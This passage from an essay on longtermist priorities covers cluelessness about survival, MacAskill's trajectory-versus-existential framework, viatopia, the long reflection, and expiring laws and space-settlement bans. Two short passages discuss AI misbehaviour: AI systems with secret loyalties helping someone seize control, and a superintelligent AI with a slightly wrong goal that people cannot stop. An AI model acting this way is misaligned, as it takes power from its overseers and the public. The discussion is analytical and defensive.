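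On 1 January 2026, a forum user called 12345 defended survival as a principled default. The user argued that extinction removes every later chance to correct a mistake, while survival preserves the capacity to solve new problems. On this view, people don't need to estimate welfare across cosmic history to justify preserving that capacity. If everyone accepted that they were clueless and stopped acting, civilisation would collapse, so people need some way out of the paralysis.

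Buhler answered that the default still depends on a claim about welfare, because problem-solving capacity is good for everyone only if people eventually use it to make things better. Someone could value the existence of agents from Earth for its own sake, whatever they did to others, but Buhler found that arbitrary. Buhler also saw no good reason to think that empowering our descendants is impartially better than doing the opposite. This seems a fair reply to the argument as 12345 put it, since a civilisation could preserve its problem-solving capacity and use it to run factory farms on other planets.

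Many people still find it hard to believe that we could be clueless about whether it is better to survive. A contributor to the forum thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week* wondered how altruists could be unable to decide even whether it is better to "be alive and learn things", and asked whether an ambitious paperclip maximiser should be clueless too. The comparison is a little misleading, because a paperclip maximiser that survives can expect to keep its goal or pass it on to its copies, while present people have no assurance that their descendants will share their goals. Like the young man at the doctor's, the maximiser has far better reason than present people do to trust the later chooser.

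The dispute remains open. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that a forum competition for replies to the cluelessness argument drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but did not award a separate prize of up to $50,000. The essay *Cluelessness* recommends at least being honest about one's reasons. Someone who works on AI risk because nobody has offered anything better may act just like someone who believes they have weighed all the consequences, but will probably be more willing to change course.

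Buhler prefers to escape paralysis by setting long-term effects aside and helping animals whose suffering we can reliably reduce now, an approach philosophers call *bracketing*. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes a version in which we leave out everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. Most people alive today would clearly be worse off if a pandemic or nuclear war killed them, so they stay in the calculation, while beings millions of years from now probably drop out. Bracketing could therefore support preventing extinction even if the option to stop were worth nothing, although we would also have to count the effects on farmed and wild animals alive today.

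## Keeping future generations able to decide

A pandemic that killed everyone would end the choice about space settlement, so deferring that choice requires preventing such a pandemic. But prevention doesn't make later generations wiser, kinder or better coordinated. People who want those generations to have a real choice can try to make human survival more likely or to make them better able to decide, and with limited money they have to judge which would help more.

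### Survival or fitness

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi separate the two with a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the same time or money. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the action's impact is

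(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

They call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's *existential impact*, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. Px(Kx − Kb) is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

Their hypothetical world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the future's value by 5%. Its existential impact is +0.01 (Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1) and its trajectory impact is −0.05 (Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95). Given that 5% loss, the government would be worth forming only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Bostrom's rule of thumb *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, recommends forming it anyway.

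K depends on future agents' fitness to decide. In the 60/40 example, the future is worth 12 units if its agents always settle, and 48r more if they refuse bad settlements with probability r (ignoring mistaken refusals). If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and r is zero, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.12 units, while raising r by one point is worth about 0.43. Once r passes 65%, the extra point of survival is worth more, because the people who survive will usually decide well. For a pessimist who reverses the odds to 40/60, extra survival has negative value until r reaches 44%, but an extra point of r is worth about 0.65 units even when r is zero.

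Civilisations that would go extinct without intervention are also likely to be worse than average at deciding. MacAskill (2025) credits this point to Philip Trammell in *Better Futures*. Suppose half of all possible civilisations are well coordinated, with a 2% risk of extinction and an r of 0.8, and half are badly coordinated, with an 18% risk and an r of 0.1. Nine out of ten civilisations saved by removing the risk would be badly coordinated. The saved civilisations would have an average r of 0.17, compared with 0.45 for all civilisations, and a saved future would be worth about 20 units instead of 34.

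MacAskill argues that there is more to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives than from making survival more likely. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10% as good as the best feasible one, guaranteeing survival adds 2% of the best feasible value in expectation. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

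Even if the future could be much better, we may not know how to improve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the argument and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. At Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless some lock-in event preserves them. The timing of lock-in therefore matters. If nothing locks in for a thousand years, today's reforms may fade, but later people will still be free to choose. Lock-in within decades could make the reforms matter enormously, but would leave little time for anyone wiser to take over.

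MacAskill also expects other people to look after survival. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone would pay to see distant galaxies put to their best use. Christopher Clay objected that the official figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than it reflects public feeling, and Tremlett doubted that a measure used for small safety investments is much use for judging extinction. The US spends far less than that on preventing extinction, so the willingness to pay may be mostly theoretical.

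### How the debate week divided

The symposium was part of Existential Choices Debate Week, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Users considered whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by raising the value of futures in which we survive. *Announcing*, the post introducing the event, invited them to place their avatars on an axis from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Existential Choices Debate Week* lists 175 comments on the main thread and 154 at the symposium.

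People who favoured work on preventing extinction mostly doubted that the alternative was feasible. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a user called Bella agreed with the statement mainly because of pessimism about how tractable other work was. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett added that visions of the future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, and was uncomfortable doing more than ensuring there is a future.

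Others thought additional effort should not go toward survival. Derek Shiller argued that everybody has a reason to worry about extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Michael St Jules, who sees no value in creating happy beings for their own sake, gave priority to the welfare of the enormous numbers who might exist anyway. The user MarkLee thought avoiding extinction would be bad if humanity never overcame its moral failings, and good otherwise. David Mathers had no idea which side was right, and DiGiovanni called that the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

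Some of the disagreement was about the size of the risk, which could lead people to vote differently even if they agreed on everything about future agents. Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life originating on Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill tentatively gave 1–5% for passing the point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligent AI, put the chance that such a system would wipe out the biosphere this century at roughly 90% without an enforced moratorium.

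A count of votes would be hard to interpret in any case. The statement defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it wouldn't count as extinction if an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation. In *Clarifying “Extinction”*, MacAskill warned that this would confuse people, because most work on AI safety then counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. At least one voter, William Kiely, deliberately ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement as ordinary readers would understand it. The voters were also forum users who chose to take part, so their views are weak evidence of what the public or most philosophers think.

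The forum user jackva complained that few projects differ predictably in whether they prevent extinction or improve the future. This is true of a lot of work, such as treaties that make war less likely. The distinction between preventing extinction and improving the future is more useful for proposals that would help future people choose well but do little to keep them alive.

### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) names the condition that such proposals aim for. A *viatopia*, as MacAskill uses the word, is a society that hasn't reached the best kind of future but is heading for one nearly as good, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. MacAskill thinks we can recognise a society that is well placed to choose without knowing what it should choose, just as lost hikers can see that they should climb to higher ground.

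He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose a perfect society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found those societies repellent. *Protopians*, in Kevin Kelly's term, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligent AI arrives, because many huge problems may come at once and people will have to choose, for instance, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

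His provisional list of what a viatopia needs covers every condition for successful deferral. Scientific knowledge helps people judge what settlement would be like, the ability and motivation to reflect help them improve their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win help with both. The ability to coordinate lets them carry out a decision. Material wealth, gains from trade and a low risk of catastrophe are useful whatever a society wants, just as health and freedom are useful to people whatever their plans.

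Two items on the list conflict. MacAskill wants a wide range of futures to stay open, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them open. A society that protected free debate so firmly that no later majority could abolish it would also lock in today's idea of what free debate requires. That may be worthwhile, but it takes one choice away from later people.

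Viatopia could also fall short for people with disvalue-focused views even if it achieved its aim, because a society with an excellent chance of a near-best future might still have a small chance of a terrible one. MacAskill's draft estimate is that suffering deserves around 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Someone who gives suffering a thousand times the weight could reasonably accept a lower chance of the best futures in exchange for a much lower chance of the worst.

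A commenter in the *Discussion Thread* worried that keeping options open probably isn't enough, since people may overlook better futures if nobody is thinking about how to bring them about. Future generations could also debate their options forever without acting on any of them.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill earlier promoted one version of viatopia, the *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then spend as long as it needed working out what the most flourishing society would be. The reflection would mainly improve knowledge and values. It assumes coordination, because it would end as soon as somebody acted on their own conclusions.

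Critics doubt that such a period is feasible because it would need strict limits. How much coercion those limits would take depends on how many people are able to do something irreversible. If launching a settlement takes the budget of a large country, inspectors need to watch only a few dozen sites, and everyone else can live as they like. If a small company with capable AI systems can do it, inspectors may have to watch every factory and data centre on Earth. The government employing them might then become the main threat to free debate, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

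The limits could be narrower than the phrase "long reflection" suggests. People could go on trading, inventing things and arguing about politics, as long as nobody launched space settlements or seized permanent control. Such a pause would do very little harm to people alive today. A pause on AI or medical research would harm them much more, because some would die of diseases that faster progress could have cured.

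Delay loses only a tiny share of the stars we could reach. Another commenter in the thread estimated that taking a long time to get AI right loses a galaxy's worth of resources every year. With billions of galaxies in reach, a thousand years of delay at that rate loses at most about 0.0001% of them.

The greater drawback of waiting is that humanity might die out in the meantime. In the 60/40 example, suppose humanity reflects for 300 years with a constant risk of extinction, and that settling at once would remove this risk completely. The second assumption favors settling. The table shows how high the risk can be before settling now becomes better.

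| Who decides after 300 years | Value if humanity survives the wait | Highest tolerable risk of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who are always right | 60 | 42% |
| Agents who are right four times in five | 38.4 | 32% |
| Agents who refuse 30% of bad settlements and no good ones | 26.4 | 23% |
| Agents who refuse 10% of bad settlements and no good ones | 16.8 | 11% |

A dangerous wait can be worthwhile if the people who decide at the end of it are much wiser than we are, but even a moderate risk is too much if they are only slightly wiser. The table leaves out the possibility that careless or malevolent people take over during the wait, which could make waiting worse than any decision made today.

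A user called Maxime Riché raised the idea of giving the task to a superintelligent AI whose goal would be to work out which goals to pursue. This might shorten the wait and reduce the need for coercion. Tremlett was sceptical, because we don't understand present models well and what a model writes may not represent its goals. If developers got the goal slightly wrong, the system could carry out a long and sophisticated inquiry into the wrong question, and people might be unable to stop it from acting on the answer.

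### Commitments that expire

Governments could also keep choices open by making new laws and institutions temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests *reauthorisation clauses*, under which a law or institution ends after a fixed period unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea, and argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

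More recently, countries used interim agreements to create Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. He recommends interim agreements for other questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of space.

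Future people must be able to act on what they learn, and expiry dates help ensure that they can. Expiry dates can also greatly change the case for a risky institution. If the world government had to dissolve after a century, and did so without lasting damage, it would reduce the future's value by 5% only if it refused to dissolve. It would then be worth forming as long as the chance of refusal was below 20% and the danger from bioweapons had passed by the time it dissolved.

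But a government with loyal AI police might ignore a law's expiry date. The people in power when the law comes up for renewal may also be worse than those who wrote it, and the clause would then give them a convenient chance to rewrite it.

Useful protections expire along with harmful ones. A ban on settlement with 20-year terms needs fourteen renewals to last 300 years. If each renewal has a 95% chance of succeeding, the ban has about a 49% chance of lasting that long. At 99% per renewal, the chance is about 87%. The ban might be more likely to last if it continued unless a large majority voted to end it.

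Expiry dates also work badly for permission to do something irreversible. For example, the expiry of a 20-year licence to settle other stars would not remove the settlers already there.

MacAskill suggests that the period could be measured in "subjective" time, for example by how much computation computers had performed. If most political debate takes place among fast digital minds, twenty calendar years could contain centuries of argument, and a law might be badly out of date long before it came up for renewal. But a period measured in computation could also end within a few months, before biological humans had understood the question.

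### Leaving space unclaimed for now

A temporary ban on claiming or settling space would apply this approach to the decision at the centre of the debate. It would give people time to learn and preserve the ability to stop, which is most valuable before the first launch.

MacAskill's proposal covers resources inside the solar system as well as other stars. The Sun emits about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. A country or company with a brief technological lead could claim enough of this energy to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and could then decide about settlement on its own.

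The rules could range from an outright ban to a requirement for international approval or a non-binding agreement. They could also take effect only once certain conditions are met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easier to accept limits on an industry that barely exists. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that either makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement or allows it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks this might meet little resistance.

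The same lack of interest could prevent such rules from being adopted. According to MacAskill, the relevant parties don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. In 2025 he described US policy as very permissive towards private extraction of space resources. Companies that have invested under permissive rules will have reason to oppose stricter ones.

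A trigger could also come too late. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's didn't grow, it would go from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to matching it in a little over three years. Negotiators would have to agree on the details of the ban beforehand, because most important treaties take at least that long to negotiate.

Even a ban that everyone obeyed would only postpone the question of who gets what. If the most powerful country in 2100 dictates the terms when the ban ends, the delay will have helped other countries only if they used the time to become stronger or to agree on fair rules.

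### Keeping power divided

Most of these measures fail if one person or a small group takes control. An autocrat can cancel renewal dates, lift a ban on settlement and end public debate. Drawing on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, MacAskill describes three ways advanced AI could help someone take control. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could have sole access to systems that are good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

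The proposed defences spread control more widely. AI developers could train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and security rules could limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. Access to very capable AI advisers might help citizens protect their power once employers and armies no longer need their labour.

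Preventing autocracy mainly protects values and knowledge, because many people with different views keep a say in decisions and can criticise each other. It does less for coordination and could weaken it, since a ban on settlement is easiest for a dictator to enforce.

The earlier formula for coordination gives a rough idea of the trade-off between freedom and control. A dictator who can certainly enforce any decision might have a 20% chance of wanting to refuse a bad settlement and a 10% chance of wanting to refuse a good one. Deferring to this dictator is worth 3.6 units more than settling now. A freer world might have a 60% chance of wanting to refuse a bad settlement and the same 10% chance for a good one. Deferring to it is worth more than deferring to the dictator if it can enforce its decisions at least 16% of the time. So deferring to a freer world can be better even if that world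 is much less able to enforce its decisions, as long as it keeps some of that ability.

The measures can also work against each other. MacAskill would like to slow the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, because this would delay many irreversible decisions at once. But if the United States slowed down, China could try to overtake it, and limits on software research are hard to enforce. A country with a large lead could slow down without being quickly overtaken, but it would also be well placed to dominate everyone else. MacAskill therefore prefers a leading country that spreads power across several companies and has strong protections against a takeover, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a fully global project.

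He is more hopeful about an agreement than this rivalry might suggest. Political leaders who are already powerful have little wish to gamble on a new world order, and spying would make it hard to race ahead unnoticed. A guaranteed 80% of a very large gain is also better than an 80% chance of all of it. This reasoning will not appeal much to a leader who cares more about beating the other side than about the size of the gain.

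### Decisions that can't wait

Future generations can't make a decision well if they can no longer influence it by the time they understand it. MacAskill and Assadi list several choices that could have lasting effects, including the goals of the first human-level AI systems, the form of the first global government and the initial legal status of digital beings. MacAskill compares the process to billiards, because a choice made today may matter mainly by setting up a later event that locks something in.

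Precautions against s-risks belong on this list. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that we can't rely on future agents to avoid s-risks by default, and that we should spend some resources on preventing the worst outcomes in advance. If compassionate people lose control, their descendants may learn exactly what went wrong but be unable to correct it.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is a mistake. Suppose people today would choose the right precaution 60% of the time, people a century from now would choose it 90% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that anyone will still be able to act then. Waiting would succeed 45% of the time, so acting now is better. Waiting would be better only if the chance of still being able to act were above two-thirds.

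It is better still to take a precaution now that later people can revise. They would correct it if they could, and otherwise it would remain in force. With the same figures, this succeeds 75% of the time. Provisional legal protection for digital minds would be one example, since a later government could withdraw it if research showed that those minds felt nothing.

A few precautions might deserve to be permanent. One participant in the discussion of the 2023 post noted that even an undesirable lock-in could be worthwhile if it prevented something worse. A permanent ban on creating minds to torture them would take an option away from future people, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make them want it. A permanent ban on all digital minds would be much riskier, since it could rule out most of the good lives that will ever be possible.

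MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. One of his reasons is that s-risks are hard to reduce reliably, and many people who tried have concluded that they can't tell what helps. This is a good reason to be cautious about elaborate plans, but a weaker objection to simple rules that would be easy to adopt now and hard to adopt later. Hardly anyone today would lose money from a law against making digital workers suffer, but a company that owned a billion of them might fight it for decades.
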